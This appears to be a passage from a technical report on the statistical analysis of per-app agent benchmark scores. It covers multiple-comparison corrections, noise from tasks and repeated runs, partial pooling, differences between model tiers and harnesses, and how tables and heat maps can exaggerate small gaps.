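The Bilibili and WeChat gaps should be judged against the whole table they come from. Four models form six pairs, which makes 102 comparisons across 17 apps. If all four models were equally good on every app and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about five of the 102 would look significant. Fisher's test is conservative, so it would produce fewer. Only the Bilibili gap has a Fisher p-value below 0.05, and the WeChat gap has the next lowest, which is roughly what chance would produce.

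The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. A gap is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 102, or about 0.0005, and none comes close. Even if all eight Bilibili disagreements favoured GPT-5.5, the corrected p-value would be 0.8. Holm's method, a common refinement, applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so it also finds no significant gap.

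Bonferroni's correction is arguably too strict when the comparisons overlap. If the gaps between models A and B and between B and C are known, the gap between A and C follows from them, so each app has only three independent gaps. Even with 51 comparisons instead of 102, the most favourable Bilibili result has a corrected p-value of 0.4. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which uses the correlations between comparisons but requires results for individual tasks.

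Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 differs by 52 points between Amap and Bilibili. If these apps had been chosen in advance, a difference that large would have a p-value of about 0.001. But they are the most extreme of the 136 possible pairs among 17 apps for these two models, and correcting for that selection raises the p-value to about 0.17.

These results do not show that the models are equally good on each app. The correction reduces false positives, but it also makes an already weak test much less able to detect real differences. With 30 tasks per app, the corrected test has 80% power only if the true gap is around 56 points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 940 tasks per app, compared with 390 without the correction.

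### Comparing the spread with the noise

Instead of testing gaps one by one, an evaluator can check whether scores vary across apps by more than sampling error would produce. On average, the measured variance is the sum of the true variance and the sampling variance, so subtracting the sampling variance from the measured variance estimates how much the apps really differ.

Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the 17 applications have a standard deviation of 18.3 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 8.5 points, based on the average across apps of s(1 − s) ÷ n, where s is the app's score and n is its number of tasks. Subtracting this variance from the total leaves a true spread of √(18.3² − 8.5²), or about 16 points. Most of the variation in the model's scores therefore comes from real differences between the apps' tasks.

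The same calculation gives a different answer for the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which has a standard deviation of 12.7 points across apps. Independent noise alone would produce about 12 points, which leaves an estimated true spread of only about 4. That estimate is very uncertain, because with 17 apps, noise of 12 points would usually produce a measured spread between 8 and 16. A single test of whether the gap is the same on all 17 apps gives a p-value of 0.37.

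Pairing could overturn this result. If the two models tend to pass and fail the same tasks within an app, the noise in their gap is smaller than 12 points, and more of the 12.7 points must come from a real interaction:

| Correlation between the models' results within an app | Spread expected from noise | True spread of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 points | 4 points | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 9.3 points | 9 points | 0.03 |

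A correlation of 0.4 is possible, though the totals for Bilibili allow at most 0.44. The published tables therefore show that apps differ in difficulty, but not whether the better model depends on the app. Results for each task might answer that question without new runs.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, provides a precedent for such an overall test. It compares three agents on different models and uses one joint test for any interaction between agent and model, alongside Holm-adjusted tests for the individual pairs. A joint test needs no correction for 102 comparisons, but it cannot identify which apps cause the interaction.

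### Repeated runs

Testers who cannot write more tasks can run the existing ones several times, but this removes only part of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model may give different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises from the choice of questions. Repeated runs average out the prediction noise but leave the data noise unchanged.

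Miller's formula for the required number of tasks separates the two:

n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ₁² ÷ K + σ₂² ÷ K) ÷ δ²

K is the number of runs per task, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the two models' variances between runs of the same task. ω² is the variance across tasks of the true gap between the models, and more runs per task do not reduce it.

As an illustration, suppose that a model's chance of passing varies evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Then σ₁² and σ₂² are both 1/6, and ω² is 1/12. (Miller's own example uses 1/9 for ω², but these assumptions give 1/12.)

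| Runs per task | Detectable gap with 30 tasks | Tasks needed for a 10-point gap | Total runs per model for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 327 | 327 |
| 3 | 23 | 153 | 459 |
| 10 | 17 | 92 | 920 |
| Unlimited | 15 | 65 | Unlimited |

Repeating each task three times improves precision considerably, but the benefit of further repeats soon shrinks. For a fixed number of runs, new tasks always give more precision than repeats. Repeats make sense when tasks take a lot of work to write but little to run.

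*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming agents in a game engine, ran each of 13 models 16 times on each of 84 tasks, for a total of 17,472 attempts. Even with this much repetition, the smallest gap it can detect with 80% power is 9.2 points for the median pair of models, and ranges from 6.2 to 11.7 points across all pairs. The assumptions in the table above predict about 10 points. No app in AppSim-Bench has even half as many tasks, so no amount of repetition is likely to make its per-app comparisons precise.

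Advice on the number of runs can therefore mislead readers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power when scores vary by 1.5 points from run to run. That is correct for an improvement on the same set of tasks, but it does not mean that the improvement would carry over to new ones.

AppSim-Bench's temperature setting of zero does not solve the problem either. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so every chance below one-half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the runs no longer reduces the error.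 An agent's behaviour is less predictable than this because it takes many steps, but agreement between two runs at temperature zero is still weak evidence that a score is precise.

### Related tasks and unreliable judges

The calculations so far assume that tasks are independent. When tasks are related, like those built from one template in WebStep, an app effectively has fewer of them. For example, 40 tasks in ten groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, provide about as much information as 21 independent ones.

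Clustered standard errors account for this without assuming a value for the correlation. For every pair of tasks in the same group, the formula multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one (1.34 versus 0.44 points). But the method needs many groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

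Grouping also matters for the 3.2-point improvement that Tran and colleagues found in five kinds of app when they gave agents a list of sub-goals. McNemar's test, which treats all 2,285 pairs of runs as independent, gives a p-value below 0.001. The researchers also resampled the 115 combinations of agent and app as whole groups, which gave an interval of 0.3 to 6.1 points, barely excluding zero. Treating the pairs as independent would give an interval of about 1.3 to 5.0 points.

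The right grouping depends on whether the reader wants to generalise to new tasks or to new apps. For new tasks on the same 17 apps, a suite average on AppSim-Bench has a margin of 4 points. For apps outside the benchmark, each app counts as one group. Claude Opus 4.7's app-weighted average then has a standard error of 18.3 ÷ √17, or 4.4 points, and a margin of about 9 points. Even this wider margin assumes that the 17 apps are a random sample of the apps people use, and benchmark developers do not choose apps at random.

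A language model used as a judge may be more lenient towards one agent, which can lead a statistical test on its verdicts to show a difference that does not exist. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail verdicts, closer agreement with human reviewers reduced these false positives but did not eliminate them. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random sample of the runs and the analyst uses those labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias. The evalstats implementation requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged tasks. AppSim-Bench avoids the problem because programs check its results, but a benchmark that used a judge and had a similar number of tasks per app would have too few to correct each app's results separately.

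### Why the worst app looks worse than it is

Readers of a table of application scores tend to notice the lowest one, which is more likely than the others to understate the agent's true score. Suppose an agent's true score is 50% on each of 17 apps and each app has 33 tasks. On average, its lowest measured score would be about 34% and its highest about 66%. With new tasks, the agent would probably score close to 50% on both apps.

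The largest gap between two models is inflated in the same way. If Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were equally good on every app and their results were independent, the largest of their 17 per-app gaps would typically be about 25 points. The largest measured gap is 27 points, on Bilibili.

Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each score towards the average, and it moves scores further when they contain more noise:

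pooled score = w × measured score + (1 − w) × average score, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

τ is the true spread across apps, which is about 16 points for Claude Opus 4.7. Its WeChat score has a standard error of 11.6 points, so w is 16.2² ÷ (16.2² + 11.6²), or 0.66. The pooled score is 0.66 × 68.8 + 0.34 × 51.8, or about 63%.

| App | Tasks | Measured score | Weight on the measured score | Pooled score |
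|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | 16 | 69% | 0.66 | 63% |
| Zoom | 20 | 60% | 0.69 | 57% |
| Amap | 28 | 79% | 0.81 | 74% |
| Ele.me | 40 | 72% | 0.84 | 69% |
| WhatsApp | 40 | 12% | 0.91 | 16% |

Pooling changes these scores only moderately, because the apps really differ, but it changes the gaps between models much more. If the models' results are independent, the estimated true spread across apps of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is about 4 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's 25-point lead on WeChat shrinks to about 3 points. If the results have a correlation of 0.4, that lead shrinks to about 9 points. Gemini 3 Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.5 on WeChat shrinks to about 5 points if results are independent.

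A full version of this method estimates all the scores together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to pass-or-fail results, with tasks nested in groups and groups nested in larger domains. The paper recommends this approach particularly for groups with fewer than 20 results, where ordinary tests are unreliable. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which also estimates how difficult each task is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

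Luettgau and colleagues argue that this approach makes a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because one model estimates every quantity at once. The argument is reasonable when the model pools the gaps, since chance gaps then shrink towards the average. A Bayesian analysis without pooling lacks this protection. If every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely in advance and the models' results are independent, the 13-to-7 result on WeChat gives Gemini 3 Pro a 98% probability of being the better model there. The calculation doesn't account for the other 16 apps or for WeChat being picked because of its large gap.

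### What partial pooling assumes

The simple formula assumes that we have no information distinguishing the apps except their measured scores, that the true scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and that the estimate of τ is accurate. With only 17 apps, that estimate is uncertain. A Bayesian model needs a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. Luettgau and colleagues see the choice of prior as a way to make assumptions explicit. Bowyer and colleagues warn that informative priors can introduce bias, and they use flat ones.

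The main objection is that pooling can hide a real outlier. Suppose GPT-5.5 cannot find a control that many WeChat tasks require, and its true deficit to Gemini 3 Pro on WeChat is 38 points. The pooled estimate would still be only about 5 points, because there is little sign of gaps that large on the other apps. Although pooled estimates are most accurate on average across all apps, this one would lead WeChat users to underestimate a serious weakness.

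Results from other agents can help to identify a real outlier. WhatsApp is Claude Opus 4.7's lowest score, and the formula raises it to 16%. None of the 19 agents in AppSim-Bench passed more than five of the 40 WhatsApp tasks, so there is little reason to attribute the low score to bad luck. A statistical model that estimates each app's difficulty from all the agents' results would therefore move the score less. It would help less with an interaction, which is a weakness on an app that affects only one agent. For those cases, it seems best to publish the measured and pooled scores together and review the failed runs on any app where the two differ widely.

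### Alternatives to pooling

**Grouping similar apps** gives each comparison more tasks without a statistical model. Zoom and Tencent Meeting have 46 tasks between them, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60% on one and 58% on the other, so combining them into a video-call score loses little information. Combining the two messaging apps loses more, because their combined score of 29% hides the gap between 12% on WhatsApp and 69% on WeChat. Grouping treats apps of one kind as identical, whereas partial pooling estimates from the data how similar they are.

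**Adding tasks** is the only one of these methods that gives new information about the app. As in Ndzomga's shortened benchmarks, tasks of medium difficulty are the most useful for comparing models. A task's value for ranking is p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This value is highest at a pass rate of 50% and half as high at about 15% and 85%. But a set made up only of medium-difficulty tasks would not represent what people ask of the app, so its average would be a poor application score. Testers could write a representative set for the score and add medium-difficulty tasks for the comparison.

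Naming comparisons in advance reduces the correction without adding tasks. Someone who decides, before seeing any results, to compare two models only on WeChat makes one comparison instead of 102 and can use the ordinary 5% threshold. Outsiders need evidence that the decision came first. *Identical Runs, Different Results* labels each analysis as planned or added after the runs.

For AppSim-Bench, the most practical approach may be to take hypotheses from the existing table and test the most interesting ones on new tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's lead on WeChat is a good candidate. If the true gap is near the measured 38 points, about 30 new WeChat tasks would give 80% power to detect it, even without pairing. If the true gap is half as large, the test would need about 110 tasks. Both numbers are far below the 6,630 tasks needed to detect 10-point gaps on every app, and the result would need no correction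 for the earlier comparisons that suggested the hypothesis.

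## How application results differ between stronger and weaker models

Most of the comparisons so far involved models with similar suite averages, but many buyers choose between a strong, expensive model and a weaker, cheaper one. They can save money if the weaker model does almost as well on the one app they need, but its suite average will be misleading if it does much worse on that app than on others. Weaker models look more uneven across apps than stronger ones in some benchmarks and less uneven in others, and much of this difference comes from the scale on which scores are measured.

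### What counts as a tier

A model tier is a group of models of similar size, price, product line or measured score, and these definitions often disagree.

Size usually means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Companies publish it for models that anyone can download but rarely for commercial ones. Some models have two sizes because they use only some of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, for example, uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. Larger models do not always do better. On the AnyAppBench tasks that Tran and colleagues took from AndroidWorld, MAI-UI-8B (8 billion parameters) beat UI-Venus-Navi-72B (72 billion) 42.5% to 33.7% in the original apps and 28.8% to 24.7% in the new ones.

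Companies use product names to rank their models, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from highest to lowest, but a higher-ranked model does not always score higher. In AppSim-Bench, by Feng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 127 of the 557 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the tier above, passed 117. Newer versions do not always score higher either. Doubao Seed 1.6 passed 218 tasks, version 1.8 passed 179 and version 2.0 passed 163. Release dates often differ between tiers, so a comparison of Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 mixes the effects of size and age.

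A model that charges less per word can still cost more per completed task. In AppSim-Bench, Haiku 4.5 averaged 31.6 actions per task and Opus 4.7 averaged 14.0. Dividing these averages by each model's success rate gives about 139 actions per completed task for Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 would therefore cost less per completed task only if each of its actions cost less than a fifth as much as an Opus 4.7 action.

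The most direct way to define a stronger model is by its measured score, but which model scores higher can depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the WebStep websites (85% to 83%) but lower on AppSim-Bench (27% to 29%). Grouping models by their scores on the benchmark under study also exaggerates the gap between groups, because some models reach the top group partly by luck and would do worse on new tasks.

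Harnesses also often differ between tiers. In WebStep, Chung and colleagues gave Claude's agent a list of the page's elements along with each screenshot, following Anthropic's example software, while the other five agents worked from screenshots alone. In AppSim-Bench, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models shared one adapted harness, but the Qwen and Doubao models used their makers' prompts. These differences may explain part of any gap between tiers in either benchmark.

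### Floor and ceiling effects

WebStep most strongly suggests that weaker agents' results vary more between sites. The difference between an agent's best and worst site is 16 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24 for GPT-5.4, 48 for Qwen3.5, and between 51 and 62 for the three small agents.

Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect. An agent that averages 85% can score at most 15 points above its average, however easy a site is. A floor effect works the same way near 0%. To see how large these effects can be, take an invented agent whose odds of success (passes divided by failures) are three times as high on its easiest app as on a typical one, and a third as high on its hardest:

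| Score on a typical app | Hardest app | Easiest app | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25% | 21 points |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 21 points |
| 98% | 94% | 99% | 5 points |

The apps differ by the same factor in every row, but the agent looks most uneven when its typical score is 50%. Comparing odds, or their logarithms (log-odds), removes this effect. The WebStep results look like this on both scales:

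| Agent | Worst site | Best site | Difference | Odds on best site ÷ odds on worst | Standard deviation of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 93% | 16 points | 4 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 91% | 24 points | 5 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 | 26% | 74% | 48 points | 8 | 0.57 |
| Fara | 13% | 64% | 51 points | 12 | 0.73 |
| GUI-Owl | 11% | 67% | 57 points | 17 | 1.03 |
| UI-TARS | 9% | 71% | 62 points | 25 | 1.01 |

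The small agents' scores still vary more across applications, but the difference is smaller when measured by the standard deviation of log-odds. UI-TARS's spread is four times Claude Sonnet 4.6's in percentage points and about twice as large in log-odds. Qwen3.5's scores vary only slightly more than GPT-5.4's in log-odds, because most of the 48-point gap between Qwen3.5's highest and lowest scores comes from one site, housing. Without housing, its scores range from 52% to 74%.

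Claude's agent received page elements, which may have helped it on sites where buttons are hard to find. This cannot explain the whole pattern, since GPT-5.4 had only screenshots and its scores still varied less across sites than those of the small agents. For a buyer, how high the scores are may matter more than how much they vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on its worst site than any small agent did on its best.

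Log-odds can also mislead near the ends of the scale, where one or two tasks can change them a great deal. Chung and colleagues conclude that agents differ more as tasks get harder, partly from results on tasks with one, two or three near-matches to the right item. Going from one near-match to three lowered Fara's rate of finding the item from 64.1% to 32.8% and Claude's from 98.7% to 89.8%. Fara lost far more percentage points, but Claude's odds fell by a factor of almost nine and Fara's by less than four, which would make Claude's agent the more sensitive of the two. However, one failure in 78 tasks would give a rate of 98.7%, and with two more failures Claude's factor would have been below three. The log-odds comparison is therefore too unreliable to overturn their conclusion, while the comparison in percentage points is affected by the 100% ceiling.

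AppSim-Bench shows the opposite pattern in percentage points. The gap between best and worst app is 66 to 78 points for its four leading models and 26 to 51 points for the five agents with the lowest suite averages. The leaders average about 50%, where scores have the most room to vary, while the weakest agents score near zero on many apps. All 19 agents score near zero on WhatsApp, so results on that app barely distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones.

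This difference also disappears on the log-odds scale. Across the 17 apps, the standard deviation of scores is 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 13 for Haiku 4.5. In log-odds, the standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.9, and sampling error accounts for a good part of both. The log-odds calculation adds half a pass and half a failure to each app, because Haiku 4.5 passed no WeChat tasks and the logarithm of zero is undefined. AppSim-Bench therefore gives little reason to think that either model is more uneven than the other.

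### Apps on which a lower tier wins

The order of the tiers holds on most apps in AppSim-Bench. One of the four leading models has or ties for the best score on 15 of the 17 apps. Reversals are more common between models with closer overall scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Haiku 4.5 overall by 152 passes to 127 and leads on ten apps, but Haiku 4.5 leads on four, and they tie on three. The largest reversal is on the travel app Ctrip, where Haiku 4.5 passed 16 of 35 tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed eight.

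Haiku 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 on Ctrip is weak evidence that it is better at booking travel. The gap has a p-value of about 0.08 under Fisher's test, before any correction for the 2,907 possible comparisons between the 19 agents. On Booking.com, the benchmark's other travel app, Sonnet 4.6 had nine passes and Haiku 4.5 had three.

Sonnet 4.6 reached the 50-step limit in 253 of its 557 runs in this test, and in 222 of those it repeated the same action at least three times in a row. Only one of the 253 runs succeeded. In the other 304 runs, Sonnet 4.6 passed 151 tasks, or 50%, close to the 53% that Opus 4.7 achieved in its runs that ended before the limit. This comparison favors Sonnet 4.6 because it leaves out far more of its runs, and agents tend to run out of steps on harder tasks. Still, a harness that helped the model stop repeating actions might raise its scores considerably. Feng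 and colleagues report these repetitive runs by agent, not by app, so they do not show how many of the Ctrip failures were of this kind. Haiku 4.5 had nearly as many such runs (221), so they do not fully explain its lead.

Doubao Seed 1.6 trails the four leaders by about ten points overall but beats all of them on two Chinese apps. On RedNote, a social-media app, it passed 12 of 29 tasks, while the leaders passed seven or eight. On Tencent Meeting, it passed 17 of 26, while no leader passed more than 15. Chance would often produce gaps of this size. Against a leader with eight passes, the RedNote result has a p-value of about 0.4.

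On RedNote, three other models from Chinese companies also beat all four leaders. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 11 tasks, and Qwen 3.6 Flash and Doubao Seed 2.0 passed nine each. Their training data may have included more of RedNote, or their makers' prompts may suit its screens better than the harness that the leaders shared. Familiarity with Chinese apps in general is a less likely explanation, because Doubao Seed 1.6 passed only three of 16 tasks on WeChat and 13 of 40 on JD, and every leader did much better on both.

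AnyAppBench contains a much clearer reversal. Each agent had 30 runs on Chrono, one of its clock apps, with three runs for each of ten tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, the two strongest models that worked alone, failed all 30. The other 11 agents, several of them running on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, passed between 15 and 28. One of the 11 paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model that chose where to tap, and it passed 28, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently work out how to set an alarm. Either it had trouble hitting the right controls in Chrono when working alone, or something went wrong in the test runs. Either way, its high suite average did not reveal that it had failed every run on one app.

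### How much each model loses on new apps

AnyAppBench also shows how the choice of scale affects a comparison of tiers. Tran and colleagues observe that models with high scores on the original apps lose the most when they move to new apps with the same goals. On tasks inherited from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.1% to 52.1% and UI-Venus-7B from 25.1% to 22.5%. On the newly written tasks, the small model's loss was much larger:

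| Tasks and model | Original apps | New apps | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Factor by which odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 29.0 | 36% | 3.9 |
| Inherited: UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | 2.6 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Newly written: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 58.9% | 20.1 | 25% | 2.6 |
| Newly written: UI-Venus-7B | 32.8% | 21.9% | 10.9 | 33% | 1.7 |

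Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more points than UI-Venus-7B in both groups of tasks, but on the newly written ones it kept three-quarters of its successes, while UI-Venus-7B kept two-thirds. The drop in points measures how many more requests will fail after switching apps, but the share of successes lost is a better measure of how well a model's skill carries over. Gemini 3.1 Pro is still the better choice because its score on the new apps is more than twice UI-Venus-7B's in both groups.

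Models with high starting scores tend to lose more partly because of how the loss is calculated. A model that starts at 25% cannot lose 29 points. Because the loss is the starting score minus the score on new apps, good luck on the 11 original apps raises both the starting score and the loss. This may have happened with UI Voyager-4B, which fell from 53.9% to 28.6% on the inherited tasks, one of the largest losses in the study, but only from 23.2% to 19.1% on the newly written ones. Its high starting score could also come from training on tasks like those in AndroidWorld.

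Rankings of models by points lost are not stable. Across the 13 agents, the correlation between points lost on inherited tasks and on newly written ones is about 0.1. The study therefore gives only weak evidence about whether stronger or weaker models lose more points.

### When the same help has opposite effects

Giving every model the same harness seems the obvious way to compare tiers fairly, but a harness can help one tier and harm another. iOSWorld, the iPhone benchmark by Jang and colleagues, tested six models in two conditions. In one, the model received only screenshots. In the other, it also received the element tree, a structured list of the buttons, text fields and other items on the screen with their names and positions. The table shows the number of tasks each model passed:

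| Model | All 133 tasks: screenshots only | All 133 tasks: with element tree | 27 single-app tasks: screenshots only | 27 single-app tasks: with element tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (26%) | 69 (52%) | 19 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 (29%) | 62 (47%) | 21 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 (20%) | 53 (40%) | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 (28%) | 38 (29%) | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35 (26%) | 21 (16%) | 19 | 18 |
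| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 17 (13%) | 14 (11%) | 11 | 13 |

With screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 Mini beats the larger GPT-5.4 by eight tasks and ties with Claude Opus 4.6. With the element tree, it trails GPT-5.4 by 32 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 by 48. An evaluator who ran only one condition could conclude either that the cheaper model is as good as the expensive ones or that it is far worse, depending on the condition.

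Jang and colleagues attribute much of the large models' gain to fewer problems with opening and switching apps. In the element-tree condition, some models could launch an app by name instead of looking for its icon, but the paper's list of available actions shows that the Claude and GPT models did not have this command. For those models, the exact positions in the tree are probably a more important cause. When they had only screenshots, about one in ten of their taps was followed by another tap close by, which suggests a miss. Taps that target an element by its identifier almost never show this pattern.

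The smaller models may have trouble with the amount of text, since the tree adds about 3,100 tokens (word fragments) at every step. GPT-5.4 Mini failed 22 of the 35 tasks it passed with screenshots alone when it was also given the tree. Jang and colleagues see this as a limit on how much context the model can use. The results by task type fit that explanation. GPT-5.4 Mini's passes on multi-app tasks, which usually take many steps, fell from 11 of 60 to one, while its single-app results hardly changed.

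However, small models can benefit from other kinds of help. When Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 35B-A3B screenshots and app-specific commands, such as one that logs a meal in the calorie tracker, its success rate rose from 13% to 25%. Its earlier failures seem to have come more from lacking a convenient way to act than from misunderstanding the tasks.

Stronger and weaker models may be closer on single apps than the suite average suggests. With the element tree, Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than three times as many tasks overall as GPT-5.4 Mini, but on single-app tasks it passed 22 and GPT-5.4 Mini passed 18. This comparison is rough because there were so few single-app tasks.

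A test in one shared harness shows which model does better in that harness, which is what a developer who already uses it needs to know. Someone free to choose both model and harness needs each model's score in a setup that suits it. AppSim-Bench reports only shared-harness results for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and its harness includes a text list of screen elements. If such lists affect Haiku 4.5 as they affect GPT-5.4 Mini, a simpler harness might raise its scores, but nobody has tested this on AppSim-Bench.

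### Whether the differences shrink as models improve

If models keep improving, the differences between apps in percentage points may grow at first but must eventually shrink, because every score approaches 100%. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the suite average on AppSim-Bench rose from 17% to 50%, and the gap between the best and worst apps grew from 38 points to 69. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the average rose from 33% to 50% and the gap from 58 points to 78. The two strongest agents in WebStep, at 83% and 85%, have much smaller gaps. This pattern matches the rise and fall in the invented agent's table, but it combines two benchmarks with different tasks.

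On AnyAppBench's inherited tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average is more than twice UI-Venus-7B's, but their scores vary about as much across the new apps, with standard deviations of 29 and 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are also more even in some kinds of app than in others. In the five contacts apps, its pass rates ranged from 67% to 100%, while UI-Venus-Navi-72B's ranged from 0% to 77%. In the six clock apps, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rates ranged from 0% on Chrono to 100% on Google Clock.

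Higher accuracy does not necessarily make an agent's results more repeatable. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* follows 15 agents on two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of general research tasks. It finds that accuracy has risen steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability has improved only slightly. It also finds that smaller models are often at least as consistent between runs as larger ones. Princeton University suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

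A floor effect may contribute here too. The tracker scores outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1. One agent with 17% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another with 50% accuracy has only 0.55. A weak model's low score on an app may therefore be highly repeatable, which helps a buyer who wants to rule the model out.

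The newest models in these per-app tables are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the tables cannot settle how much application results differ for the best models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from WebArena-Pro, which reports results by domain instead of by app. The gap between the best and worst domains is 33 points for GPT 6.1 Sol and 23 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5's results on the music and video applications were even further apart. Both models' suite averages are still near the middle of the scale, where application scores have plenty of room to differ.

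## How application results are displayed and reported

The design of a table or chart affects whether a small gap between application scores looks like chance or a real advantage. The AppSim-Bench tables, for example, print the best score on each app in bold. On ten of the 17 apps, that score is tied or leads by one task, and it never leads by more than three.

### What each display can show

| Display | What a reader can learn | What a reader cannot learn |
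|---|---|---|
| Table with the best score in bold | Exact scores and the top model on each app | Whether a lead is larger than sampling error |
| Bar chart | The rough size of each score and gap | Whether a gap is larger than sampling error, unless the chart has error bars |
| Heat map | Patterns across many models and apps | The size of a gap, if the colours are relative and the cells have no numbers |
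| Task-by-model grid | Which tasks each model passed, and where two models disagree | How models compare on one app, unless the grid sorts tasks by app |
| Interval plot | Which true scores are compatible with each result | Which tasks caused a gap |

Bar charts also exaggerate differences if the axis does not start at zero. On an axis that starts at 49%, Claude Opus 4.7's AppSim-Bench bar (50.27%) would be more than twice as tall as Gemini 3.1 Pro's (49.55%), although the gap is only four tasks out of 557.

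### The same scores in two tables

Feng and colleagues print application scores to two decimal places. In that style, the four leading models' results on three apps look like this:

| App | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 60.00% | 65.00% | 45.00% | **75.00%** |
| YouTube | **65.71%** | 57.14% | 57.14% | 57.14% |
| Bilibili | 63.33% | 80.00% | **90.00%** | 73.33% |

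A reader could easily conclude that each company's model has a speciality, with Google's best at video calls, Anthropic's at YouTube and OpenAI's at Bilibili. The next table gives the same results as numbers of passes, with 95% Wilson intervals:

| App | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 20 | 12 (39–78%) | 13 (43–82%) | 9 (26–66%) | 15 (53–89%) |
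| YouTube | 35 | 23 (49–79%) | 20 (41–72%) | 20 (41–72%) | 20 (41–72%) |
| Bilibili | 30 | 19 (46–78%) | 24 (63–90%) | 27 (74–97%) | 22 (56–86%) |

Now the three specialities look doubtful. Claude Opus 4.7's lead on YouTube is three tasks, and all four intervals overlap on every app.

Two scores' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant, because the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two scores' standard errors. On Bilibili, the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlap by about four points, yet the gap is significant before the correction for multiple comparisons. An interval for the gap itself avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 leads by 27 points, with an interval from about 5 to 46 points if the results are independent. This interval is not adjusted for the gap having been picked from a large table.

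Feng and colleagues publish Wilson intervals only for their test of whether people could tell the simulated apps from the real ones. They list the number of tasks per app in a separate table from the scores, so a reader has to combine the two to see that 75.00% on Zoom means 15 out of 20 tasks.

### Heat maps with relative colours

Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* tests agents on simulated business applications, using a benchmark developed by the software company Zapier. Its results page includes a heat map of models and apps. For each app, green marks the best of the models the reader has selected and red marks the worst. The colours rescale when the selection changes.

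If the shades in between are proportional to the scores, a cell's position between red (0) and green (1) is

(score − lowest selected score) ÷ (highest selected score − lowest selected score)

Two invented apps show what this formula leaves out:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar app | 92% | 91% | 90% | 2 points |
| Invoicing app | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40 points |
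| Colour on both apps | Green | Halfway | Red | |

The choice of model hardly matters for the calendar app, but on the invoicing app Model A succeeds twice as often as Model C. The colours show the same difference on both apps. If a reader removes Model C from the selection, Model B turns red on both apps, although its scores have not changed.

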